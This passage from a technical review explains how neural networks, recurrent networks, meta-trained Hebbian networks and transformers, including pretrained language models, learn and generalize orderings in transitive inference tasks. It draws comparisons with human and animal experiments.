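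Singh explains why the embeddings form a line by showing that the smallest embeddings with a sufficient gap between neighbours lie on a line in rank order. The proof assumes an additive code, in which the network compares one score per item, so it does not show why training would produce a ranking rather than a local code. It also predicts evenly spaced ranks, but the gaps found are wider at the ends. Singh attributes this to end items appearing in only one comparison, but that is also true in the proof, where the spacing is even.

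These networks differ in their activation functions, starting weights, penalties and input formats. None of the studies varies all of these one at a time, so the cause of the conflict is still unknown. Lippl and colleagues show that strong feature learning can destroy transitivity, but not that it usually does.

### One reversed pair

A ranking also fails when the order contains a cycle. Cheng and Lippl study this case with a task they call transitive inference with exceptions. Training covers the neighbouring pairs and one reversed pair. Their main example is a list of nine items, A to I, in which the reversed pair is F beats D. Because D beats E and E beats F, these three items form a cycle, with an ordered section on each side.

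The network has to memorize the loop and still generalize elsewhere. It should infer that A beats C within a section, and that C beats G across the loop. Cheng and Lippl do not score untrained pairs that combine a loop item with an outside item, such as B and E, because the right answer is unclear. They checked their scoring rule against Texas Hold'em by sampling sets of starting hands whose odds of beating each other had this structure. The rule usually predicted the better hand.

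If the reversed pair joins the last item to the first, the list becomes a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Psychologists call this task transverse patterning and have tested humans and animals on it. An additive network cannot learn it, but a network with some pair-specific units can.

Cheng and Lippl solve the task exactly for a wide network with a fixed hidden layer and a penalty on large readout weights. The output is

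f(j, k) = rⱼ − rₖ for untrained pairs

f(j, k) = m·yⱼₖ + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ) for trained pairs, with m = α / (α + 1/c)

where y is the correct label, α is the conjunctivity factor and c is larger when the penalty is weaker. The number m measures how much of a trained answer comes from memory. With no penalty, m = 1 and the network gives every trained answer exactly, provided α is above 0.

Each rank is the sum of two parts, rⱼ = uⱼ + vⱼ. The first part, uⱼ, is the rank from the sinh formula for an ordinary list, now with cosh λ = (1 + 1/c)/(1 − α). The second is the change that the exception causes. If item p beats item q against the order,

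vⱼ = S · (1 − uₚ + u_q) · (D(j, p) − D(j, q))

D(i, j) = cosh((min(i, j) − ½)λ) · cosh((n − max(i, j) + ½)λ)

where S is a positive number that is the same for every item. The first bracket is the amount by which the ordinary ranking misses the exception's target of 1. The second spreads the correction over the list, so that it raises items near p and lowers items near q.

Without a penalty, these formulas give the following ranks for the nine-item list. The ranks of F to I are those of D to A with the opposite sign.

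| Item | Ordinary list, α = 0.15 | F beats D, α = 0 | F beats D, α = 0.15 | F beats D, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.24 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.67 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.35 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.15 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The additive network (α = 0) ranks D, E and F equally, so it gives no answer for pairs within the loop. With α = 0.15, the ranks rise from −0.19 for D to 0.19 for F, although two of the loop's three comparisons favour the earlier item.

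Cheng and Lippl trace this reversal to two competing penalties, one on the squared ranks and one on the pair-specific terms. Suppose the network used pair-specific terms only inside the loop. The ranks would then have to fall by exactly 1 per item from A to D and from F to I. The penalty on the squared ranks is smallest when each group is centred on zero, which would put D at −1.5 and F at 1.5. But the pair-specific terms would then have to overcome a large difference in the wrong direction on DE and EF. The penalty on those terms is smallest when D, E and F have equal ranks, so the solution is a compromise in which the ranks rise slightly from D to F.

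The reversal also changes the ranks of items outside the loop. The rule from the ordinary list still holds for these items, so the rank of C is (1 − α)/2 times the sum of the ranks of B and D. D's low rank lowers C's rank, and by symmetry F's high rank raises G's. The margin on CG falls from 0.70 in the ordinary list to 0.30 with the exception. At α = 0.5 it is −0.04, so the network wrongly ranks G above C.

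### Memorizing the loop and generalizing across it

Without a penalty, any α above 0 is enough to memorize the loop, but generalizing across it requires a small α. In the nine-item list, the network ranks C above G only if α is below 1/3. Adding one item to each ordered section lowers this limit to 0.17, while adding two items to the loop lowers it only to 0.31. Lengthening the ordered sections moves C and G towards the middle of the list, where ordinary ranks are closer together. Comparisons within a section, such as AC, remain correct for every α below 1.

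A single hidden layer of ReLU units has an α of about 0.15, so it meets all three limits, though only narrowly in the list with longer ordered sections. Deeper networks do worse. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in random ReLU networks, each combination of items becomes more distinct with depth until the code is fully conjunctive. Their formula gives an α of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.39 for two, three and four fixed hidden layers. A fourth layer would therefore make the nine-item network fail on CG.

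*A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* (Cheng and Lippl, 2025) presents an earlier version of the theory and gives a limit of 0.3 for seven items with E beating C. This appears to count comparisons between loop items and outside items. In the later solution, E overtakes B at α = 0.28, but B stays ahead of F for every α below 1.

Here, a penalty on large weights can cause systematic errors that push performance below chance, although such penalties often improve generalization to data that resemble the training set. The penalty affects the ranks only through λ, so strengthening it distorts them exactly as a more conjunctive code (a higher α) would. But it also lowers m, so the network has less memory to correct the distortion.

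For the trained pair DE, the output is m + (1 − m)(r_D − r_E). Because r_D − r_E is negative, the answer becomes wrong once m is small enough. The same happens to EF. The network always gets the reversed pair right, because F already ranks above D.

The value of α determines which errors appear first as the penalty strengthens. With α = 0.15, CG becomes wrong when c falls below 3.6, while DE and EF stay correct until c is about 1.0. With α = 0.05, the loop fails first, at c = 4.1, and CG follows at 2.4. A more conjunctive code thus preserves the memorized pairs longer but makes generalization fail earlier.

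Transverse patterning does not have this problem. Every item wins once and loses once, so all the ranks are zero and the output on a trained pair is m·y. A stronger penalty shrinks this output but never changes its sign. A fully circular relation is therefore easier to memorize than a loop inside an otherwise ordered list.

### Tests on language models

Cheng and Lippl tested these predictions on the four pretrained language models they also trained on ordinary lists: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 2 and 4 billion. The lists contained invented sports teams, real baseball teams or poker hands, and one version of the poker task reversed all the correct answers. Each prompt began with two example questions about teams or hands outside the list. The researchers drew 100 random lists for each type of team and 50 for each version of poker.

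They again used three training methods: fine-tuning all the weights (only for the smaller model in each family), LoRA, and a linear probe, which trains only the readout and penalizes departures from its original weights.

The main prediction held. The models generally answered new comparisons within a section better than chance, while their accuracy across the loop varied widely and sometimes fell below 50%. Accuracy inside the loop also varied, but it was lower on DE and EF than on the reversed pair FD, and it fell below chance only on DE and EF. The prediction that DE and EF would be harder is distinctive because one might expect FD, the pair that contradicts the order, to be the hardest.

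The effects of list length and regularization also matched the theory. Under full fine-tuning, adding items to the ordered sections reduced performance more than lengthening the loop did. In the linear probes, a stronger regularization penalty lowered accuracy on both AC and CG, but only CG eventually fell below chance. The probe results are weaker evidence because a linear probe is mathematically almost the same as the theory's network. Full fine-tuning is a harder test, but it was run on only two small models.

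LoRA fitted the theory less well. Its overall performance was much worse, though the broad contrast between comparisons within a section and across the loop remained. Lowering LoRA's rank often improved performance on the loop, even though a lower rank allows only simpler weight changes and so might be expected to act like a stronger penalty.

Prior knowledge had an effect that the theory does not describe. On ordinary lists, most models generalized better from real poker odds than from reversed ones, but Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters generalized better from reversed odds. On lists with an exception, the researchers found no consistent advantage for real odds.

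### What a fixed representation leaves out

The theory treats all items as interchangeable, so it does not account for two poker hands sharing an ace or for information a model already has about their strength. Lippl and Stachenfeld relaxed this assumption by giving items and combinations random vectors, which made some items more alike than others by chance. Individual networks then departed from the theory, but their average behaviour still followed it.

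The fixed hidden layer is a more serious restriction because it makes some relations impossible to generalize. Suppose a network is trained on pairs such as A with B and B with C to learn that A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another. It should then infer that A and C match. But on untrained pairs, a network with a fixed hidden layer can only add a score for the first item to a score for the second, so its outputs on AC and DF have the same sum as its outputs on AF and DC. This makes the task impossible, since AC and DF should both be positive and AF and DC both negative. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that rich networks can solve it. Rich learning also helps on the same-different task that Tong and Pehlevan studied.

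Cheng and Lippl leave the behaviour of rich networks on lists with exceptions to future work. A local code could store the loop without disturbing distant ranks, or it could lose the order altogether. Intermediate outcomes are also possible. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita et al., 2026) shows that on some tasks networks generalize best when learning is neither fully lazy nor fully rich.

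## Networks that learn a new order from trial to trial

The networks described so far mostly receive both items of a pair at once and learn a single order through long training. People and animals often have to compare an item in front of them with one they saw a moment ago, and they can revise a whole order after learning one new fact. Researchers have built networks for each of these tasks.

### Holding the first item in memory

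In Kay and colleagues' delayed task, a network's recurrent connections have to retain the first item across a blank gap until the second appears. The network's response time is how long one of its outputs takes to reach 85% of its maximum.

The simplest solution appeared in networks with trainable input weights, small starting weights and a penalty on large weights and activity. Three dimensions captured about 98% of the variation in their activity, so the researchers could roughly see how the networks worked. The first item moves the activity to a point on a line, where A to G are arranged in order. During the delay, the activity rotates by about half a turn, which takes each point to the opposite side of the line's centre. The second item then adds its own position to the rotated activity.

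Suppose A to G have positions 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. If B comes first, the activity starts at 2 and rotates to −2 by the end of the delay. If D follows, it adds 0, and the total of −2 leads the network to choose the first item. If A follows instead, the total is −2 + 3 = 1, and the network chooses the second. The half-turn changes the sign of the first item, so adding the second item subtracts the first rank from the second. To check that the rotation was enough, Kay and colleagues extracted it from a trained network and fed the items into this simplified system. The activity still separated cleanly by correct choice.

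Other networks reached the same answers with different geometries. Some had fixed random input weights, so they could not learn inputs that placed the items on a line. On an index that is 1 for a perfect line, these networks scored 0.29 at the start of the delay, about the same as random points. In the fixed-input networks with small starting weights and a strong penalty, the recurrent connections then moved the items towards a line, and the index rose to 0.73. In networks with trainable inputs, large starting weights and no penalty, the index fell from 0.49 to 0.39. Their items often ended up in a V shape, which resembles patterns in some brain recordings.

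The solutions also predict different response times for pairs that include A or G. If the first item's code shrinks to 80% during the delay in the example above, A followed by D gives −2.4 and D followed by A gives 3, so the network should respond faster when the end item comes second. If the code grows to 120%, A followed by D gives −3.6, and the network should respond faster when the end item comes first. The codes of end items shrank in the networks with the subtractive solution and grew in most of the others.

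A shrinking code is not obviously a defect, because memory for the first item may be unreliable. A learner that forgot the first item completely and treated it as average would still answer 33 of the 42 ordered pairs correctly.

Kay and colleagues then tested the prediction on people. Through an online platform, 392 participants learned an order of seven fractal images, with one second between the two images of a pair. They had 144 trials on neighbouring pairs and then 252 on all pairs. The researchers analysed data from the 292 people who were above chance by the end of training. When these people first saw untrained pairs without an end item, they chose correctly 60% of the time. Among the 65 who had learned the training pairs best, the figure was 75%.

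Of the 292 participants, 189 responded faster when the end item came first. The difference was statistically clear for 48% of these 189, but for only 6% of the people who showed the opposite pattern. This counts against the networks with the subtractive solution, which consistently showed the opposite pattern. Networks with trainable inputs and somewhat larger starting weights matched the participants best. This is surprising because in earlier work, small starting weights and strong penalties made networks resemble brain recordings more closely.

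The experiment does not show that people use any of the remaining solutions. Someone who sees A first already knows the answer and can prepare to press the key before the second image appears. This head start could produce the observed pattern however the brain compares ranks.

### One fact that joins two lists

Each of these networks still learned its order slowly, by gradient descent. In a task called list linking, a learner first learns two separate ordered lists, A to D and E to H, and then learns that D beats E, so every item in the first list ranks above every item in the second. Monkeys and humans can infer the joint order quickly, without revisiting the old pairs.

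An example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the learner has given both lists the ranks 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so E is 3 above D. If training on DE moves only D and E, by equal amounts, until D is 1 above E, D rises to 0.5 and E falls to −0.5. But C is still at −0.5, so the learner now wrongly ranks D above C. The correct adjustment raises all of A to D by 2 and lowers all of E to H by 2, although six of these eight items are not on the screen. A method that changes only the items shown, such as the Rank Learning Rule, would need more trials on the old pairs to correct the error.

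A 2023 brain-imaging study examined this kind of adjustment in 34 people, who learned to order twelve unfamiliar objects by an invented quality called "brispiness". The objects were split into two sets of six, and people first trained only on pairs of neighbours within each set. After this training, they compared objects across the sets by their positions within each set, so they tended to rank the top object of the lower set above the second object of the upper set. The next 20 trials compared only the lowest object of the upper set with the highest object of the lower set.

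Many participants rearranged the entire order after those 20 trials. The lower-scoring half mostly kept the two lists separate and treated the new fact as an exception, even though they answered the linking pair correctly 86% of the time. Before the linking trials, the activity patterns for the objects in parietal and prefrontal areas formed two overlapping lines, one for each list. Afterward, they formed one long line. This change was greater in people who joined the lists more completely, though the correlation does not show that the change caused the joining.

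The researchers trained a small network in the same way. Under ordinary gradient descent, it reproduced the two overlapping lines but learned the linking pair as an exception, even after prolonged training on that pair. They then added a table that recorded the network's certainty about the relation between each pair of items. With this table, an update to one item also moved the others in proportion to that certainty, so training on the linking pair shifted the rest of each list as well.

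Linking succeeded when certainty built up at a rate of about 0.1. At a much lower rate, the network never became certain enough to move a list as a whole, and at a much higher rate, the two linking items broke away from their lists. Both failures fitted the choices of the lower-scoring people well, so we cannot tell from those choices which one, if either, occurs in people. It is also unclear how neurons would store the table.

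### A network that controls its own learning

In *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, Miconi and Kay used meta-training rather than specifying a method for joining lists. In meta-training, an outer optimization shapes a network to be good at learning new problems by itself. Others have also applied meta-training to same-different judgement.

Their network has 200 recurrent units and learns a new order in each episode. Each episode uses a new list of four to nine random items, with 20 trials on neighbouring pairs followed by 10 on both neighbouring and non-neighbouring pairs. After every choice, the network receives a signal indicating whether the choice was right. Between episodes, gradient descent adjusts the network's permanent parameters to increase the total reward, with the last 10 trials counting four times as much. Meta-training lasts 30,000 episodes.

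Within an episode, the permanent settings stay fixed and only a set of plastic weights, P, can change. These weights start each episode at zero. The effective strength of a connection is W + A·P, where W is its permanent weight and A sets how much plasticity affects it. The plastic weights follow a Hebbian rule, in which a connection changes according to the activity on its two sides:

P ← P + m(t) · x(t − 1) r(t − 2)ᵀ

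Here r is the units' activity and x is the summed input that each unit receives one step later. The network itself produces the signal m(t), which controls learning, much as dopamine may do in the brain. When m is zero, the connections don't change, and when it is negative, they change in the opposite direction.

Each trial has four time steps. The researchers reset the activity before each trial, so only the plastic weights can carry information from one trial to the next. The table summarizes the better of two solutions that meta-training found.

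| Step | Event | Activity | Change in the plastic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two items appear | Code for item 1 minus code for item 2 | None |
| 2 | The network chooses | Difference in learned rank, plus altered copies of both items and their earlier partners | None |
| 3 | Feedback arrives | Altered copy of the choice | Each item becomes linked to the other |
| 4 | Blank | No new input | All the recalled items move up or down the order |

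The subtraction at step 1 occurs because the input weights for the two items are nearly opposite, with a correlation of about −0.9. At step 2, the plastic weights convert each item's code into a position that reflects its rank along the direction that determines the choice. The network can therefore compare any two items once it has learned their ranks. Meta-training produced the opposite input weights without explicit instruction, but they are not essential, since networks with fixed random input weights performed similarly.

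At step 3, m is negative whether the choice was right or wrong, because the two items enter with opposite signs. Ordinary Hebbian learning would link C to a negative copy of D, and a later trial with C would then move D in the wrong direction. A negative m reverses the link, so that C and D later move together. At step 4, m is strongly negative after an error and positive or close to zero after a correct choice, so most of the learning follows mistakes.

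### Why recall joins the lists

Miconi and Kay tested list linking with 10 trials on A to D, 10 on E to H and 4 on D and E, followed by a single test pair. Over 2,000 runs, the network ordered pairs across the two lists well. It was weakest on the pairs next to the link, especially CD, and monkeys show the same weakness. In a control, the researchers replaced the linking trials with one trial on E and F. The network then did far worse than chance on pairs such as CE, because E was at the top of its list and C was near the bottom of its own.

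To see how the joining worked, they examined episodes in which D and E first appeared together on trial 20. The network always chose wrongly. Then, at step 4, the learned ranks of C and D rose and those of E and F fell, although C and F had not been shown. The network had reactivated C and F because they had earlier appeared with D and E, respectively. It also reactivated B and G, though more weakly.

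In an earlier version of the work, *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, Miconi and Kay (2023) checked this directly. A trial on D and E left C's rank unchanged if C had never appeared with D in the episode, and left F's rank unchanged if F had never appeared with E.

The recalled patterns barely resembled the originals, with correlations always below 0.1. The researchers found the recalled patterns only by calculating which activity would make the plastic weights change in the right way, and a search designed around a hypothesis can produce false support for it. However, items that the network reactivated more strongly also moved further in rank, which supports the interpretation that the network was recalling them. Neuroscientists often look for recall by searching for a repeat of the original activity, which could miss recall of this kind.

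Two of the 30 meta-training runs ended in a less accurate, passive solution. In these networks, m depends on the feedback at step 3, and learning connects the items shown at step 1 with the choice made at step 2. This is enough for passable transitive inference, but a trial on D and E changes only D and E, as in the calculation above, so the network fails to link the lists. List linking in these networks therefore requires the recall of absent items, although transitive inference does not.

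Even in the active solution, the network makes each choice by comparing two stored ranks in a single step. The items it recalls affect only what it learns for later trials. Its meta-training also included some linking. With eight items and randomly chosen neighbouring pairs, any given pair is missing from the first ten trials in about one episode in five. The network would then often have had to join two fragments of a list before the test trials.

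### A simpler design

*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) replaced the recurrent network with a feedforward one. A separate control network takes the main network's last hidden layer and the feedback as input and produces the gating signal. Only chosen layers have plastic weights, which makes the learned method easier to work out.

Levine and colleagues also made the test stricter by freezing the plastic weights beforehand. In Miconi and Kay's ordinary transitive inference test, the network still received feedback on the last 10 trials and could learn from it. The table gives accuracy on untrained pairs that contain no end items. For list linking, it includes only pairs with one item from each list. Chance is 50%.

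| Learning method | Transitive inference | List linking |
|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, two gating signals | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| AutoHebb, one gating signal | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| Best Hebbian network without a gating signal | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| MAML, a standard gradient-based method | 69.7% | 62.1% |

None of these networks practised list linking as a separate task during meta-training. AutoHebb also handled lists of 20 items after meta-training on lists of eight. When one pair appeared repeatedly, AutoHebb's gating signal weakened, which protected the rest of the order.

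Levine and colleagues removed parts of the network until it could no longer do each task. For transitive inference, a single layer of plastic readout weights was enough. This minimal network stores one rank per item and updates only the items shown, as the passive solution does. List linking needed a second set of plastic weights in a hidden layer to record which items had appeared together.

The simplest linking network uses this record differently from the network of Miconi and Kay. When an item appears, the network recalls the item's earlier partners and computes a rank from their results and the item's own. If C appears after the linking trials, for example, D's win over E counts in C's favour. The network therefore uses what it recalls directly in computing the answer, and does not have to change C's own stored results.

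Levine and colleagues conclude that meta-training, Hebbian plasticity and a self-generated gating signal are all essential to AutoHebb's performance. The list-linking scores only partly support this, since a network without the gating signal still reached 83.8%. The evidence is stronger for sorting items into matching groups, the task that networks with a fixed hidden layer fail. After learning the groups, AutoHebb with one gating signal was 86% accurate at placing a new item from a single matching pair, while the Hebbian networks without a gating signal reached at most 57%.

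### Identical facts, different rankings

Meta-training rewards networks for finding the true order, but people given the same information may settle on different orders. In *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*, Liu, Wang and Luo (2026) showed 77 people the same eight pairs from a set of eight images, four times each. Each display showed which image scored higher and by how much. The participants then judged all 28 possible pairs ten times each, without feedback.

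Only eight people were right more than half the time on every pair. Of the other 69, 64 made errors that fitted a consistent ranking. The errors were also stable, with 63 of the 69 giving the same wrong answer on at least one pair at least 80% of the time. The group's 67% accuracy on the third and fourth images averaged over people who were reliably right and people who were reliably wrong. Simulated learners that update a separate value for each item matched the group averages, but only 7 of 69 made errors that stable.

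Liu and colleagues conclude that people actively impose an overall order on the facts, which the simulated models do not do. Some of the errors may have a simpler explanation in the training pairs. The eight pairs form a ring, so someone who remembers every score difference can work out the whole order, but if they remember only which image won each pair, 494 different orders fit. These results don't determine, for example, whether the third or the fourth image ranks higher. A person could therefore hold a wrong ranking that fits everything they remembered.

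Consistency alone does not rule out stored values either, because any learner that compares one fixed value per item will be consistent, even if the values are wrong. The simulated learners contradicted themselves because noise affected each choice separately. Noise during learning could instead leave each person with a different but stable set of values. Liu and colleagues accept that lapses of attention may influence which ranking a person reaches, but argue that such noise cannot explain the consistency.

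They also recorded brain activity in 27 other people with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. About 0.7 seconds after an image appeared, the similarities between activity patterns reflected each person's own ranking better than other participants' rankings. The evidence is fairly weak, because the effect was only just significant (p = 0.041) and lost significance when the researchers included three people they had excluded for performing below chance.

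## Transformers: stored ranks and step-by-step inference from premises

Miconi and Kay's network learned each new order by changing its plastic weights. A transformer can use a new order without changing its weights if the premises are in its input. Training can also store an order in a transformer's weights, so researchers can compare the two methods within one kind of network.

A language model relies on in-weights learning when it answers, with no other information in the prompt, that Brazil has more inhabitants than Belgium, because its training text shaped the weights that produce the answer. If the prompt instead says that Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, and then asks about Ana and Carl, the model needs in-context learning because no training text describes these three people.

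### A circuit that matches and copies

Geerts and colleagues trained small transformers separately for each kind of learning. The items were seven handwritten characters, which an image-recognition network had converted into vectors. Each input sequence contained twelve labelled pairs, called the context, followed by one unlabelled pair, called the query. The transformer had to predict the query's label, +1 or −1.

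For in-weights learning, the seven characters kept the same order throughout training, and the context held unrelated pairs with random labels. For in-context learning, every sequence had a new order, and the context gave all six premise pairs in both positions. The training queries were always neighbouring pairs.

The network with the fixed order generalized to untrained pairs at every distance. Its final-layer representations varied most along a direction that ordered the pairs by signed distance, from GA at one end to AG at the other. The network trained on changing orders learned to answer neighbouring pairs perfectly, improving suddenly after about 12,000 training steps, but stayed at chance on pairs such as BD. Ten repeated runs gave the same result, and adding ordinary hidden layers did not help.

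The second network had learned to look up answers in the context. Each of its two layers had eight attention heads, which are parallel attention operations. Some heads in the first layer added information about each pair to the vector of the label right after it. In the second layer, the query attended to the label whose pair matched it and copied that label. This arrangement, called an induction circuit, works for BC, which is in the context, but the context contains no label for BD to copy.

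The network still did better than chance on pairs with an end item, for which it only has to detect which items have a single partner in the context. Partial matches, which are context pairs that share one item with the query in the same position, would have the same effect. For the query AC, the match AB is labelled +1, while the matches BC and DC have opposite labels and cancel out. For BD, all the matches cancel, because BA and BC have opposite labels and so do CD and ED.

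To test the circuit, the researchers switched off heads in the second layer. Switching off any one of the strongly matching heads made little difference, presumably because the others performed the same function. Switching off one weakly matching head caused a large drop in accuracy, which suggests that the rest of the circuit depends on information it carries. When the researchers kept only this head and one other, accuracy was higher the more strongly the other head attended to the correct label. These results are better evidence than attention patterns alone that the network's answers depend on matching, but they come from a single trained network.

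### What earlier training changes

When Geerts and colleagues added queries about non-neighbouring pairs to the training, the same architecture learned to order pairs such as BD in new lists, though this took longer than learning the neighbouring pairs. The earlier failure on BD therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from a limit of the architecture. The network trained with the added queries showed no symbolic distance effect.

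Training the network on an unrelated task also helped. Each training sequence contained twelve examples of an input x and an output Wx, plus a little noise, and the network had to work out the linear rule from them. W was a new random matrix in each sequence. After 50,000 training steps, the network correctly ordered non-neighbouring pairs in transitive inference sequences with no further training. It did best on distant pairs and pairs with an end item.

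The likely reason is that a linear rule fitted to the premise pairs gives each item its own score, producing an additive ranking. The researchers found no matching heads in this network. Its representations again arranged the pairs by signed distance, along a single direction that accounted for about 72% of the variation in the representations. In-context learning can thus produce copying or a ranking, depending on the network's earlier training.

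Geerts and colleagues also tested pretrained language models, including versions of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Gemma 3, on orders of 20 items described in the prompt. The models had to answer yes or no without written reasoning. They did better when the stated order agreed with real-world knowledge, such as whales being larger than dolphins. All but the smallest model were more accurate when asked to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle. The difference was greatest when the stated order conflicted with real-world knowledge.

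This comparison does not show that the models arranged the items along an internal line. A circle has no largest or smallest item, so the instruction may simply have been confusing. It could even have led a model not to treat the relation as transitive.

### Comparing ranks or walking through the premises

Russin and colleagues describe two algorithms for transitive inference, which they call the geometric and algebraic strategies. In the geometric strategy, the learner works out a rank for every item in advance and answers a question by comparing two ranks. In the algebraic strategy, the learner stores nothing in advance and follows the premises from one item to the next.

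Suppose the order runs from A to I and the question is about C and F. The walk starts at C and moves to one of its two neighbours at random. If it moves to D, it continues to E and reaches F after three steps, so C ranks higher. If it moves to B, it reaches the end of the list at A after two steps without meeting F, so F must be on the other side of C, and C again ranks higher. If the two items are neighbours, the learner reads the answer from the premise that pairs them.

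The two strategies lead to opposite distance effects once the learner is fallible. Suppose the difference between two stored ranks is d, and random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the comparison. The answer is correct unless the noise outweighs the difference, so

P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy therefore rises with distance.

A walk takes L steps, and the learner has time for only K. If the walk does not finish, the learner guesses:

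P(correct) = ½ + ½ P(L ≤ K)

For two items d positions apart in a list of n, half the walks go from one item towards the other and take d steps. The rest go towards an end of the list and take (n − 1 − d)/2 steps on average. The overall average for non-neighbouring pairs is (n − 1 + d)/4 steps, which grows with distance.

The table applies these formulas to nine items, with no questions about the two end items. As in the paper's illustrations, σ is 3 and K is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5.

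| Symbolic distance | Accuracy from comparing ranks | Average steps in a walk | Accuracy from walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 2.5 | 85% |
| 3 | 84% | 2.75 | 82.5% |
| 4 | 91% | 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 3.25 | 77.5% |
| 6 | 98% | 3.5 | 75% |

The reversed distance effect depends on the learner having enough time. If K were never more than 2, walking would give 70% at distance 2 and 75% at distance 6. Items at distance 6 are close to the ends, so a walk in the wrong direction finishes almost at once.

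Learning ranks takes work for each new order but makes later questions easy to answer, while step-by-step inference needs no preparation but takes more computation per question. Russin and colleagues predicted that networks would learn ranks if trained often on a few orders, and would learn step-by-step inference if trained on many conflicting ones. They tested this by training transformers on 100 orders of the same items and varying how often each order appeared. When a few orders dominated, the networks did well on familiar orders and poorly on new ones given in context. When the orders were equally common, the reverse was true. Over a broad range in between, the same network did well on both.

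### Distance effects in networks, people and language models

To compare the strategies in one network, Russin and colleagues first trained transformers to write out a walk before answering questions about many different orders. They then trained them on neighbouring pairs from one fixed list of seven items, with most examples giving only the answer. On the fixed list, accuracy rose with the distance between the two items. On new items with the premises in the input, accuracy fell with distance, and distant pairs needed more written steps.

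Training the networks to walk partly built this reversal into them. The reported accuracy was also an average over budgets of one to five steps, some of which were too short for distant pairs. Other networks, trained to write down each conclusion along the way (such as C above D, then C above E), needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs than for close ones. The effect of distance therefore depends on the form of the reasoning as well as on whether the premises are in the context.

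The 40 human participants learned the order in which imaginary aliens preferred seven images. The screen showed clues on most training trials, but people memorized the order anyway. On the trials with hidden clues, their accuracy rose from 53% to 86%. In the final tests, typical response times for the learned list stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds and did not depend on how far apart two images were in the order. For new images with the clues on screen, response times rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair.

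Response times were more consistent across individuals than accuracies. On the new images, 39 of the 40 people slowed down as distance increased. Only 22 showed both predicted accuracy trends, a rise with distance on the learned list and a fall with distance on the new images.

Russin and colleagues also tested 22 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test in-weights learning, they asked about familiar facts such as the populations of countries. To test in-context learning, they gave the models ten premises about the heights of people with common first names. Four models were no better than chance on the familiar facts. In 15 of the other 18, accuracy rose with distance on the familiar facts and fell with distance on the new premises, as predicted.

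When the models could write out their reasoning, the researchers measured how many tokens, or pieces of text, each model needed to come close to its best accuracy. They could measure this for 19 models. In 18 of them, the new premises required more tokens than the familiar facts, and the number increased with distance.

The accuracy results are harder to explain by step-by-step inference because the models answered immediately, without writing out any steps. Russin and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of layers limits how many premises a model can combine before it answers. That limit would also make distant pairs harder, but it is different from running out of written steps.

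The written reasoning does not closely follow the walking algorithm either. In the two examples shown from Qwen3-32B, the model listed all ten premises, joined them into longer and longer chains, and then checked the result. This is closer to building the order first and reading the answer from it. Distant pairs take more tokens, but several procedures would produce that pattern.

### When the premises contradict prior knowledge

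A learner that has both strategies can get conflicting answers from them. Suppose it completes a walk through the premises whenever it has time and otherwise falls back on its stored ranks. With the numbers in the table, if the premises agree with those ranks, accuracy rises from 92% at distance 2 to 99% at distance 6. If the premises reverse the ranks, accuracy falls from 78% to 51% over the same distances, because distant pairs take longer to work out and the stored ranks favor the wrong answer more strongly.

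Russin and colleagues trained transformers on examples that used one particular order of items 20% of the time, so that this order became familiar. When the premises reversed it and the networks had to answer immediately, they mostly answered according to the familiar order, except on neighbouring pairs. The more steps the networks wrote out before answering, the more often they followed the premises, and distant pairs again needed more steps than close ones.

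A second human experiment used statements about the weights of nine animals. The statements were true for 49 people and described a shuffled order for another 50, who had to follow it even when they knew it was false. The typical person took 1.9 seconds to answer with true statements and 10.3 seconds with shuffled ones. Accuracy rose with distance in the first group and fell in the second.

The shuffled statements allow a more direct test of interference, because half the questions had the same answer as in reality. At distances of 2 or more, people were right on 83% to 87% of these questions, but on only 56% to 61% of those where the statements contradicted reality. More people in the shuffled group quit or answered at chance. The main differences between the groups remained when the researchers included people who finished but answered at chance.

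The language models showed similar interference, although they were instructed to use only the comparisons given. Each of the 22 models was tested on five kinds of fact, giving 110 combinations. In 81 of these, immediate answers were more accurate when the premises agreed with reality than when they reversed it. Allowing more reasoning improved accuracy on reversed premises in 98 combinations.

Prior knowledge can also get into the reasoning itself. In one wrong answer, Qwen2.5-32B joined two chains of premises with the claim that Texas has more people than Kansas, which is true but was not in the prompt.

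### Disabling each strategy

Behaviour alone cannot show that a network uses two separate mechanisms, so Russin and colleagues interfered with each one. To disable stored ranks, they found the direction in the network's representations that best tracked the familiar order and removed it at every layer. To disable reading from the premises, they switched off the attention heads that attended most to the relevant premises during reasoning. They switched off 2 of the 32 heads in each small network and 32 of the 4,096 in Qwen3-32B.

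Removing the rank direction lowered accuracy on familiar orders but left answers after written reasoning largely intact. Switching off the heads lowered accuracy after written reasoning, with little effect on familiar orders. Both results held in the small transformers and in Qwen3-32B. Removing random directions or heads from Qwen3-32B had little effect.

The evidence that the networks use the rank direction to answer is stronger for the small transformers than for Qwen3-32B. Inverting this direction made the small transformers give the wrong answer more than half the time, especially on distant pairs. In Qwen3-32B, inversion did not push accuracy below chance, so its knowledge of populations probably does not depend on a single direction that can be inverted.

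In the small transformers that had learned a fixed list after general training, switching off random heads harmed reasoning roughly as much as switching off the selected ones, so reasoning in these networks appears to be spread over many heads.

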